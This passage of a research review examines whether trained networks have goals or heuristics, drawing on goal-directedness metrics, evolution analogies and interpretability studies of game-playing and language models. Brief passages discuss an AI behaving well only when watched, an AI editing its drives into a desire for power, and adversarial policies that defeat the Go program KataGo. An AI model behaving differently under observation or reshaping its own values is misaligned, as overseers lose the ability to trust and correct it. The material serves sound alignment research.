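Several researchers have tried to attribute goals by calculation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two descriptions of a system that moves around a grid. In the first, the system is a device that follows a rule, choosing its next move based on its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. There are about 10¹⁴ such rules. In the second, it is an agent that heads for one of four coloured balloons and occasionally makes a mistake. The method calculates the probability of the observed moves under each description, averaged over all the rules or all the goals, and then uses Bayes' theorem to get the probability that the system is an agent. The agent description also allows the goal to change partway through, as long as this is rare.

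Orseau and colleagues regard a thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They also discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It is natural to describe this network as an agent, although it can choose strong moves without searching through future positions. Their calculation, like Fernandez's comparison of description lengths, can't show whether the system plans.

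MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with *k* possible actions, their score is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(*a*|*s*) − log(1/*k*)]

Here π_β is the predicted behaviour of a system that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). If β is zero, the predicted actions are random, and if β is large, they are nearly always the best ones. E is the average over what the system actually does.

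Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best prediction gives an 80% chance to the cheese side, and its average log probability is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A random guess gets log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. But a mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because a strongly negative β predicts its moves perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that giving a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance could fix this.

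Other problems are harder to fix. The score falls when a goal is easy to reach, because success is then weaker evidence that the system was pursuing it. In a small grid with a cliff, the researchers widened the target area from one square to four, and the score for reaching it fell even though the policy was optimal in both cases. The score also depends on which outcomes the tester measures. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, while a goal that nobody thought of may not show up in the score. Finally, the score applies only to the situations in the sample, and even there it can't be used to distinguish a lookup table from a planner.

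Task performance also depends on both effort and ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate them by measuring what a model can do in simple tasks, then checking how fully it uses those abilities in a larger one. Most of the models tested did not use them fully. This method measures willingness better than task performance alone does, but only willingness to pursue the goal the tester set. A model that makes little effort may have no goal or a different one. If the model also held back on the simple tasks, the tester would underestimate its ability and overestimate its willingness.

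In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero here, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every possible behaviour in this maze scores zero, so the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They also ask how a tester could separate the goal of eating this cheese from the goals of eating any cheese or of not being hungry. With two competing mice, a move away from the cheese might be a bluff, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable as the number of possible decisions grows.

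Their criticism is convincing against any single score of how goal-directed a system is. It is weaker against a narrower question, such as whether changing one particular internal state makes a network head somewhere else. The answer to that question doesn't depend on what the tester calls the goal, though it may not settle whether the goal was cheese or the relief of hunger.

### Tests for trained networks

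Devaluation is awkward to apply to a trained network, because the network may have no equivalent of the upset stomach that puts an animal off a food. If a tester tells a language model that the thing it was seeking is now worthless, the model may treat this as a new instruction and obey it. That would show that the model follows instructions, but it would reveal little about what the model was seeking before.

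Changing the network itself avoids this. If a maze network has a goal model and the tester changes its goal from cheese to water, the network should take efficient routes to the water, even in mazes it has never seen. If the network is a collection of heuristics, a similar change would alter a few moves or just make it worse at mazes. The tester also has to check that the change affected the goal and not a belief. A system that wrongly believes the cheese is behind a door will go there, find nothing and look elsewhere, whereas a system whose goal is now to reach the door will stop there. Decoding a goal from a network's activity is not enough, as the example of the company's mission statement showed.

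A new setting can help tell a goal model from heuristics only if the two predict different behaviour there. Suppose somebody opens a gap in a wall near the start of a familiar maze. A planner that sees the gap will use it if it shortens the route. A system that follows a learned sequence of turns will walk past it, but so will a planner that fails to notice it. Responses to distractions can be ambiguous too. In the grid experiments from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the agent picked up a key in 17% of runs even though there was no door to unlock. It may have a habit of collecting keys, or it may have expected to need one.

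Comparing a system's behavior across contexts can test whether its goal is constant. A system with one goal should make the same trade-offs at work, in a game and in a conversation, unless it believes the situations differ in a way that matters to that goal. This exception is serious because a system that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching could still have one stable goal.

Training the same network several times from different random starting parameters can also help distinguish a goal from heuristics. Ten networks might learn to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze. If seven of them always go to the corner after the cheese is moved, and the other three always go to the cheese, then training did not determine which target a network learned, but each network behaves as if it has a single one. If every network instead goes to the corner in some mazes and to the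 cheese in others, and no aim explains the difference, a collection of heuristics is more likely.

Each of these tests covers one system at one level of ability. The claim about highly capable systems is about a trend, so researchers also need to repeat the tests on stronger and weaker systems. A rising success rate can't distinguish the two pictures, because both predict it, but the remaining mistakes can help. The simple-goal picture gains support if those mistakes increasingly fit a single wrong target, and the heuristics picture does if they continue to depend on the details of each situation.

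A planner with many competing drives would give mixed results. It would respond to devaluation of whichever drive was active and find new routes in unfamiliar mazes, but its priorities would change from one context to another. It takes several tests on the same system to recognise this case:

| Test | One goal model predicts | A collection of heuristics predicts | Ambiguous results |
|---|---|---|---|
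| Devalue the goal | Behaviour that served the goal stops without further training | Behaviour continues until new training changes it | Behaviour continues because the devaluation failed, or because a habit overrides an intact goal model |
| Alter the inner representation | The whole system competently pursues the new goal | A few actions change, or performance gets worse | Behaviour changes direction only partly, because the goal is one of several or the alteration was crude |
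| Move to a new setting | The system finds new ways to reach the same target | Old routines continue or break down | A planner fails because its world model is wrong, or a broad rule happens to succeed |
| Compare contexts | Trade-offs stay the same | Priorities depend on the setting | One goal combines with different beliefs about each setting, or one habit applies in all of them |
| Compare training runs | Each network's mistakes fit one target, though networks may differ | The mistakes of a single network fit no one target | All networks agree, because the same data taught them the same goal or the same rules |
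| Follow the trend with capability | Behaviour in unfamiliar settings fits one target better and better | Skills improve, but priorities still depend on the setting | The system simply makes fewer mistakes |

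## Evidence from evolution, people and organisations

People are the one undisputed example of very broad competence produced by selection. Natural selection preserved inherited traits according to one simple criterion, inclusive fitness, which measures how much a trait helps an organism or its relatives to reproduce. Yet people don't generally aim at inclusive fitness. They want food, warmth, company, status and music, and many use contraception.

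### Salt on eggs

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". To explain why a woman called Susan salts her eggs, they would ask what mechanism makes her like salt, and how well it matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene. Somebody who thinks of people as fitness-maximisers would instead ask how the salt helps her to have more descendants. Selection shaped the mechanism over many generations but can't adjust Susan's individual choices, so she will still like salt even if it is now plentiful and bad for her.

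A system that only executes instructions can still maximise something. A chess computer like Deep Blue does this by calculating a score for each position and comparing the scores when it chooses a move, so changing the scoring formula would change its play. Tooby and Cosmides were confident that no human mechanism represents fitness in this way. Contraception supports them, because it works rather like the devaluation experiments on rats. A couple using it know that sex will not lead to children, but they still want sex.

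Even so, people are closer to the planner with many competing drives than to a collection of heuristics. Tooby and Cosmides expected some evolved mechanisms to pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, and a cold person can plan a new way to get warm.

Evolution left people with many drives. That fact is more relevant here than the lesson AI safety researchers usually draw from evolution, which is that a trained system may not want what its training rewarded. The lesson would also hold for a system with one simple but wrong goal.

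### Genomes and parameters

The comparison with AI training has a serious weakness. Natural selection adjusted brains only indirectly, by changing genomes, and each brain then learned for itself. Quintin Pope estimates in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023) that a brain making two learning updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Selection changes the mix of genes slightly once in that time. Death erases what the brain learned, except for what other people picked up through culture. Gradient descent, the usual method of training networks, directly changes the parameters that produce the behaviour and keeps the result of every step.

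The genome is also small. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs can hold 6 billion bits, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells, or about 17,000 for every bit. Genes can encode a tongue that detects sugar and a circuit that makes sweetness rewarding, but it would be hard for them to specify a concept that the brain learns only later, and no Stone Age brain had a concept of inclusive fitness. A language model already has a concept of graders when reinforcement learning begins, so evolution is a poor guide to whether what training scores will become a network's goal.

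Pope also argues that a modern person's brain learns in the modern world, and so rejects the common story that humans were trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities. Ancestral and modern humans are more like two networks trained separately, with the same code but different data. The differences between them therefore don't show how a single trained network would behave in an unfamiliar setting.

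A reply to *The evolution argument sucks* suggests that training is less like evolution than like learning within one lifetime, as in shard theory's example of the baby and the juice. Evolution would then correspond to the developers who chose the reward. People still develop many drives within a lifetime, but this may simply be because their brains reward many things, including sugar, warmth and affection. A network trained on a single score would lack that source of variety. Developers often combine several scores, though, and people are better evidence about networks trained that way.

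*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that evolution succeeded in aligning humans. If intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, the historical record should contain some that became intelligent and then died out. Instead, human intelligence has greatly increased the number of humans. This is compatible with the example of Susan and her salt. Drives that never refer to fitness have so far produced extremely high fitness, which counts against the idea that a system must represent what a score measures to keep scoring highly for a long time.

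### Whether reflection unifies values

Mixed drives might still merge as a mind gets better at thinking about itself. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how this could happen if an agent learns to represent its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity.

Utilitarianism is his clearest example. Someone starts with ordinary moral intuitions, including that honesty matters for its own sake. They notice that a concern for people's welfare would explain most of these intuitions, and they come to care mainly about welfare. They now value honesty only as a means to welfare, so they start lying whenever a lie does more good, even though the value of honesty was one of the intuitions they started with.

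Conflicts between intuitions push people toward simpler values. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes in a way that kills one person. Many people approve of pulling a lever to divert the trolley but not of pushing a person onto the tracks. They also say that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. A single principle would resolve the conflict, but adopting one usually means giving up an intuition. Ngo calls the wish to keep existing values "conservatism" and thinks that utilitarians care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

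A commenter on *Value systematization* asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would replace them with a simpler W, rather than use W as a quick approximation and keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. Ngo answered that the original values are often too vague to check against. Before Darwin, for example, people had a muddled idea that organisms were well suited to their surroundings, and his theory changed what that idea meant.

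This is a fair answer, but people can also deal with vague or conflicting values by adding to them. Another commenter pointed out that a person can add an exception, so that one rule overrides another in a certain type of situation. Expertise often develops this way, as rules become finer and gain exceptions, and this kind of reflection makes the list of values longer. Somebody objected that chess experts at least have one overriding aim, to win, which they can use to decide which exceptions to make. That is true of chess, but people have no agreed overriding aim for the rest of life.

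Evidence from people gives the unifying view only limited support. Ngo notes that many Westerners have come to treat harm as the basis of morality, and that they are much less likely than others to condemn disgusting but harmless acts. But the psychologist Jonathan Haidt found this habit mainly among educated people, who had learned to discuss morality that way, so it looks more like a product of schooling than an automatic result of thinking. Ngo also says that people seldom feel any urge to systematise their tastes in food. He describes the opposite process too, in which someone who wanted a successful career in general gradually comes to care about one particular ambition.

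Most people remain divided between family, work, comfort and principle after a lifetime of reflection. Even a convinced utilitarian may defend the theory successfully in arguments but make most decisions based on older attachments. By the definition of a goal model, utilitarianism then governs only part of what that person does.

However, people have little power to act on such conclusions. Someone who decides that food is unimportant still gets hungry. An AI system that could influence its own training might be able to remove a drive it had decided was unimportant. The resulting value might not be one that its developers rewarded. Ngo imagines, for example, curiosity, a liking for new tools and a habit of stockpiling resources merging into a desire for power. Yet he expects AI systems to systematise less than people do, because brains are more limited in size and data and so need simplicity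 more. Most people's values remain divided, which is good evidence that reflection alone doesn't unify values, but much weaker evidence about a mind that can edit its own drives.

### Ranking ants, people and companies

A different approach is to compare many kinds of agent and see whether the more intelligent ones are more single-minded. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher, suspected that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the "hot mess theory". He tested this by asking 14 scientists he knew for their judgements.

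Sohl-Dickstein's 14 participants all had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Four of them each drew up a list, giving 60 entities in total: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five participants then sorted all 60 by intelligence and six others sorted them by coherence, so nobody judged both qualities. One person both drew up a list and sorted the entities. Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the starting order for each sorter.

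The instructions for intelligence asked about capability, leaving aside how effectively the entity uses it. For coherence, he put what he meant to be one question in three ways:

- How well does trying to optimise one fixed utility function explain the entity's behaviour?
- How well does the behaviour fit a self-consistent set of goals?
- How far is the entity from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

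He averaged the rankings. Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine learning models), the entities that one group judged more intelligent tended to be those that the other group judged less coherent. However, at the same estimated intelligence, the models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought they may have interpreted the question differently, and called the survey a pilot with only suggestive results. He also suggested that people might mistake actions they don't understand for incoherence. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can explain a smaller share of what it does.

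### Two meanings of coherence

The disagreement is unsurprising because the question mixes at least two properties, as a commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* noted. One is having a single simple aim, and the other is having parts that don't work against each other. A thermostat does better than a large company by the first standard, and Sohl-Dickstein's illustration of the theory puts a thermostat at the coherent, unintelligent extreme. But a company can pursue hundreds of projects without its departments undermining one another. A person who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution has a simple aim but does badly by the second standard.

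Only the second property is close to what money-pump arguments are about, so a low ranking for a company with many aims is not evidence against those arguments. The ranking does fit the view that more capable agents have aims that take longer to describe, but it could also arise because the raters found complicated agents hard to describe.

Several commenters on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the forum version of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, thought this difficulty explained much of the result. A ball rolling downhill is not a good example of goal pursuit, even though it is easy to describe as minimising its potential energy. An oak tree seems coherent too, but a dry oak in a box with a lever that dispenses water will not pull the lever. A rat might learn to. The rat is better at finding new ways to get what it needs, although the tree's behaviour has a shorter description.

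More capable agents also have more ways to look foolish. A person can run the heating with the window open, a mistake a thermostat can't make because it controls only the heating.

Another criticism is that the way organisations got onto the list could have biased the result. Suppose that organisations become well known by being either unusually clever or unusually well coordinated. Those that are neither would never come to mind, so the less clever ones on the list would tend to be the well-coordinated ones, even if the two qualities were unrelated among organisations in general. The same could be true of famous people, but this explanation is less plausible for the animals.

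Even if the finding is right, less coherent agents could still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein proposes that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. With made-up numbers, an animal that applies 90% of its 10 units of capability has an effective capability of 9, while a person who applies only 30% of 1,000 units has 300. In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the writer Gwern gave the example that people may be far less consistent than amoebas but kill huge numbers of them by pouring bleach down the drain.

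Another commenter there argued that training and markets select for capability multiplied by coherence, so AI systems that waste their abilities will lose to systems that don't. This is plausible, but such selection can raise either factor. If capability is easier to increase than coherence, the winning systems may be very capable and still quite disorganised.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reproduced the survey alongside new measurements of AI models. They reversed the coherence rankings and labelled the result "error-incoherence", their term for the share of a model's errors that comes from variation between repeated attempts. The raters had not considered errors or repeated attempts. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to treating the survey as a separate line of evidence. The objection seems right because the rankings and the measurements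 concern different properties.

Sohl-Dickstein would prefer an objective measure of coherence to rankings. For an organisation, one could estimate the fraction of money or staff time spent on activities not directly linked to its mission, after deciding whether fundraising counts. For living things, he suggests the fraction of a scarce resource, such as food or time, spent on something other than survival and reproduction. That would work better for anemones than for people. A violinist who gave up everything else to practise would be rated highly incoherent, because the measure assumes that people's goal is to survive and reproduce.

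## Evidence from inside networks that play games

Games are a good place to look for planning inside networks because their rules are known exactly. Researchers can work out what a correct plan or an accurate map would look like, then check whether a trained network contains one.

### Probes and causal interventions

When a network processes a board position, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict a fact from these activations, such as whether a square holds a white disc. They run the network on thousands of positions, record the activations along with the true answers, and fit the probe to part of this data. If the probe predicts the fact accurately on the rest, the activations contain information about it. Most probes are linear, so they multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results.

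A successful probe can mislead in two ways. First, a powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading one the network had computed, a risk that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises. Researchers reduce this risk by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with a probe given only the raw board. Second, the network may never use the information the probe finds.

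Causal interventions address this second problem. Researchers change some activations while the network is running and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. They can set activations to zero, copy in activations from another position, or use the probe's own weights. If a probe detects "this box will go up" with the weights *w*, researchers can replace the activations *g* with

*g*′ = *g* + *w*

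If the network uses this information, it should now act as if it had planned to push the box up.

### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network researchers understand best is DRC, a recurrent network that runs through its three layers three times before each move. It learned to play through reinforcement learning, without being given a search procedure or a model of the rules.

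Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Even probes given the activations for only one square did far better than probes given the raw board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

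The arrows grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several routes at a time. If a route turned out to be blocked, the network switched to a longer one, and sometimes it reassigned a box to a different target. Making the network wait five steps before moving made its plans more accurate. During training, such pauses began to help at about the time the probes could first read its plans well.

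Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process to individual weights. The network has 96 channels, each of which is a grid of activations laid over the board, and 59 of them store the plan. A high value in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. A plan develops as follows:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets place the first arrows beside them.
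2. Other weights extend each arrow to the next square. They favour straight lines and turn mostly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase the dead end, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two routes compete for a box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

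This is planning in the full sense, because the network works out where several possible pushes lead and chooses among them. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four more networks they trained from different random starting points. However, they could not explain everything the network does. It sometimes switches between boxes partway through, and a small, seemingly irrelevant change to an obstacle can change which plan it picks.

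### Altering the plan

To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which one box could take a short or a long route to its target. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers then added the "never" signal to squares on the short route and an arrow pointing into the long one. They counted the intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

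Edits to the player's path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random edits of similar size. Edits to the box's route succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits. In a different test, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 plan channels reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

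### Whether the Sokoban network has a separate goal

Eight channels mainly record where the targets are, though some also mark the boxes or the player. Other channels store the plan, so the network represents its destinations separately from its routes.

This falls short of Carlsmith's goal slot. The eight channels record where the targets are, but the rule that boxes go on targets seems to be built into the weights that start routes at both ends and join them. Making the network push boxes away from targets would probably require changing many of those weights. The successful edits to the plan are consistent with this, because they changed only the route and the boxes still ended up on the targets.

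Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and they treat the strength of the activations along a route as the network's learned measure of value. This measure differs from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step and so favoured short routes. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner. In one test, the researchers filled in all but two squares of both a 13-step route and a 7-step route, and the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter one, it chose the shorter one.

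This network therefore does plan. Its goal also has a short description, "get the boxes onto the targets", although its choices between routes depend on quirks of the search. The evidence on whether that goal stays constant comes from only one game. The network still formed plans when researchers added boxes or made walls appear, and it solved a 40-by-40 level, far larger than any in training, after they strengthened the weights that extend routes. But every Sokoban level has the same objective. Planning in one game doesn't show that a network would carry a goal into other settings, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

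### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

In an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for the goal itself. The network they examined, like the one Kokotajlo discusses, had trained on mazes with the cheese always near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where it had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

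Three distances predicted the outcome with 82% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. This would be odd for a planner that was weighing the cheese against the corner, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. It fits better with a drive that becomes active when cheese is close by, as in shard theory. (Turner, who helped develop shard theory, is one of the paper's authors.)

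About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high activations at the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer could also redirect the network. It then often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the network more strongly than any edit did, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

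Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the channels mark where the cheese is, and the edits may have changed that information rather than the network's goal. After an edit, the network acted as if the cheese were somewhere else. An edit that changed the goal would make the network seek something other than cheese.

This study is most informative about whether the network's goal stays constant. It seems not to, since the same network seeks the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. The study doesn't settle whether the network plans, because a set of rules for approaching whatever location the channels mark could respond to the edits in the same way.

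### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, combines a neural network with a hand-coded search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without that search, using puzzles with one clearly best sequence of moves. Without the search, the network has to choose a move in a single pass through its 15 layers.

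For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's choice of move. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the changed board into a run on the original board. Copying had an unusually large effect for the squares where pieces would land in later moves of the best sequence. Information about the player's second move was therefore helping to determine the first.

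Building on this work, Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one possible sequence of moves. But how it looks ahead varies greatly from one position to another.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. For each layer, they worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the network finally chose a different one. They repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally.

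The late layers seem to override the correct solution with a preference for safe play. In a general set of puzzles, 57% of those with an overridden solution involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved. When the researchers reduced the network's emphasis on avoiding the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. The training objective doesn't explain the error, because the search that supplies the network's training targets strongly favoured the correct moves. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

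The override resembles the lever-pressing habit of the heavily trained rats, except that the override is useful in most chess games. Removing the network's last layer, where most of the overriding happens, lowered its rating in a test tournament from 2268 to 1670.

On the question of planning, the chess network does look ahead, but heuristics sometimes override the result. Studying it can't settle the other two questions, because chess itself supplies one short, unchanging aim. The result also makes finding a planning mechanism a weaker basis for predicting behaviour, since the same training produced both the mechanism and the heuristics that overrode it.

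### An Othello board made of small rules

Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that probes could still recover the position of every disc from the network's activations. When researchers edited this internal representation of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The original probes were complex enough that they might have computed the disc positions themselves, but simple linear probes later succeeded too, once they were trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move instead of whether it was black or white.

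This was strong evidence for a world model, but it did not show how the network computes the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, concluded that the network probably uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might compute the state of a single square from a few particular moves nearby. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

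A commenter replied that such a collection of rules may be close to the best this type of network can do. Because the network can't loop, it needs a separate copy of the rule for flipping discs in each part of the board. If the commenter is right, the rules result from the architecture and aren't evidence that training generally tends to produce heuristics.

Othello-GPT learned which moves are legal but never had to win, so studying it doesn't answer any of the three questions about goals. It is still relevant to the distinction between a simple internal goal and a collection of heuristics, because it shows that an accurate internal map that controls behaviour can itself be the product of many heuristics. Presumably a goal model could be too.

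### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took a different approach and asked what a network carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

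*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that had worked out the law while learning to predict orbits should need only a few examples.

The transformer's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to describe them, and it found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The program found the correct law every time when it was given the predictions of a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

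The comparison may be unfair to the transformer. The force on a light planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but the planet's orbit hardly depends on that mass. The comparison model received the masses, while the transformer had to infer them from the orbits, which could explain some of the nonsensical results.

The same group's Othello experiment avoids this problem, because a list of moves fully determines the board. They gave each board a random label, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether different lists of moves that led to the same board received the same label. A transformer already trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than an untrained one (0.71). In a related test, networks often reconstructed the board incorrectly but got the set of legal moves right. The networks seem to have kept only as much of the board as their original task required.

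These results count against assuming that a network with near-perfect performance on one task has found the simplest underlying rule. They are about maps, though, and don't answer any of the three questions about goals. The theorem that general agents must contain accurate world models doesn't apply to these networks, because they learned to predict sequences and not to achieve a broad range of goals.

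### Superhuman Go programs and the cyclic attack

The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, yet it loses to a strategy that people can learn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo fails to save the ring and so loses the game.

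The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million. But the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Other people have since used it to beat several other leading Go programs.

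KataGo's designers built in a search procedure and the aim of winning, so the answer to all three questions is yes by design. Its losses come from faulty learned judgement of which stones are safe, not from lacking a goal. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. A planner with one simple, constant goal can therefore still rely on heuristics that fail badly in unusual positions, even when it is superhuman on average.

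Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the cyclic attack to its training. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. Finally, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. Every defended program lost to newly trained attackers:

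| Program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift" attack, which tricks KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further such training | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
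| The same | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences stopped nearly all the attacks that the programs had trained against, and more search made most new attacks less effective. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the 65% win rate in the first row fell to 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions.

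Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same idea. In a comment on the forum version of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer wrote that the attack on the vision transformer and the separately trained attack on the nine-round defender were both still cyclic. To a human, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against, and Tseng and colleagues note that a novice can easily be told what to do. The programs seem to have learned defences against particular shapes rather than the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured.

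## Evidence from inside language models

The game-playing networks each learned a single game. A language model uses the same parameters to do arithmetic, write poetry and operate websites, so researchers can look for both heuristics and planning in one system.

### Sums from overlapping rules

Arithmetic is a useful test because a short algorithm, the column method that children learn, works for numbers of any length. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for something like it in four open language models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The models had to complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any working.

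To find the neurons that mattered, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation, one at a time, with its value from a different sum. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Of these neurons, 91% followed a recognisable pattern. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the numbers in that range slightly more likely. Others respond to simpler facts, such as the first number being even. The model reaches 158 through the combined effect of many such neurons, none of which singles out that number by itself.

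Silencing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on sums that fitted the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. Nikankin and colleagues also examined snapshots of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training. In every snapshot the model relied mainly on the rules, with no sign that a general algorithm had preceded them or was replacing them.

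The way these models split numbers into tokens may explain part of the result. Llama 3 takes in any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input lacks the separate digits that the column method needs. A model that takes in one digit at a time might learn a different method.

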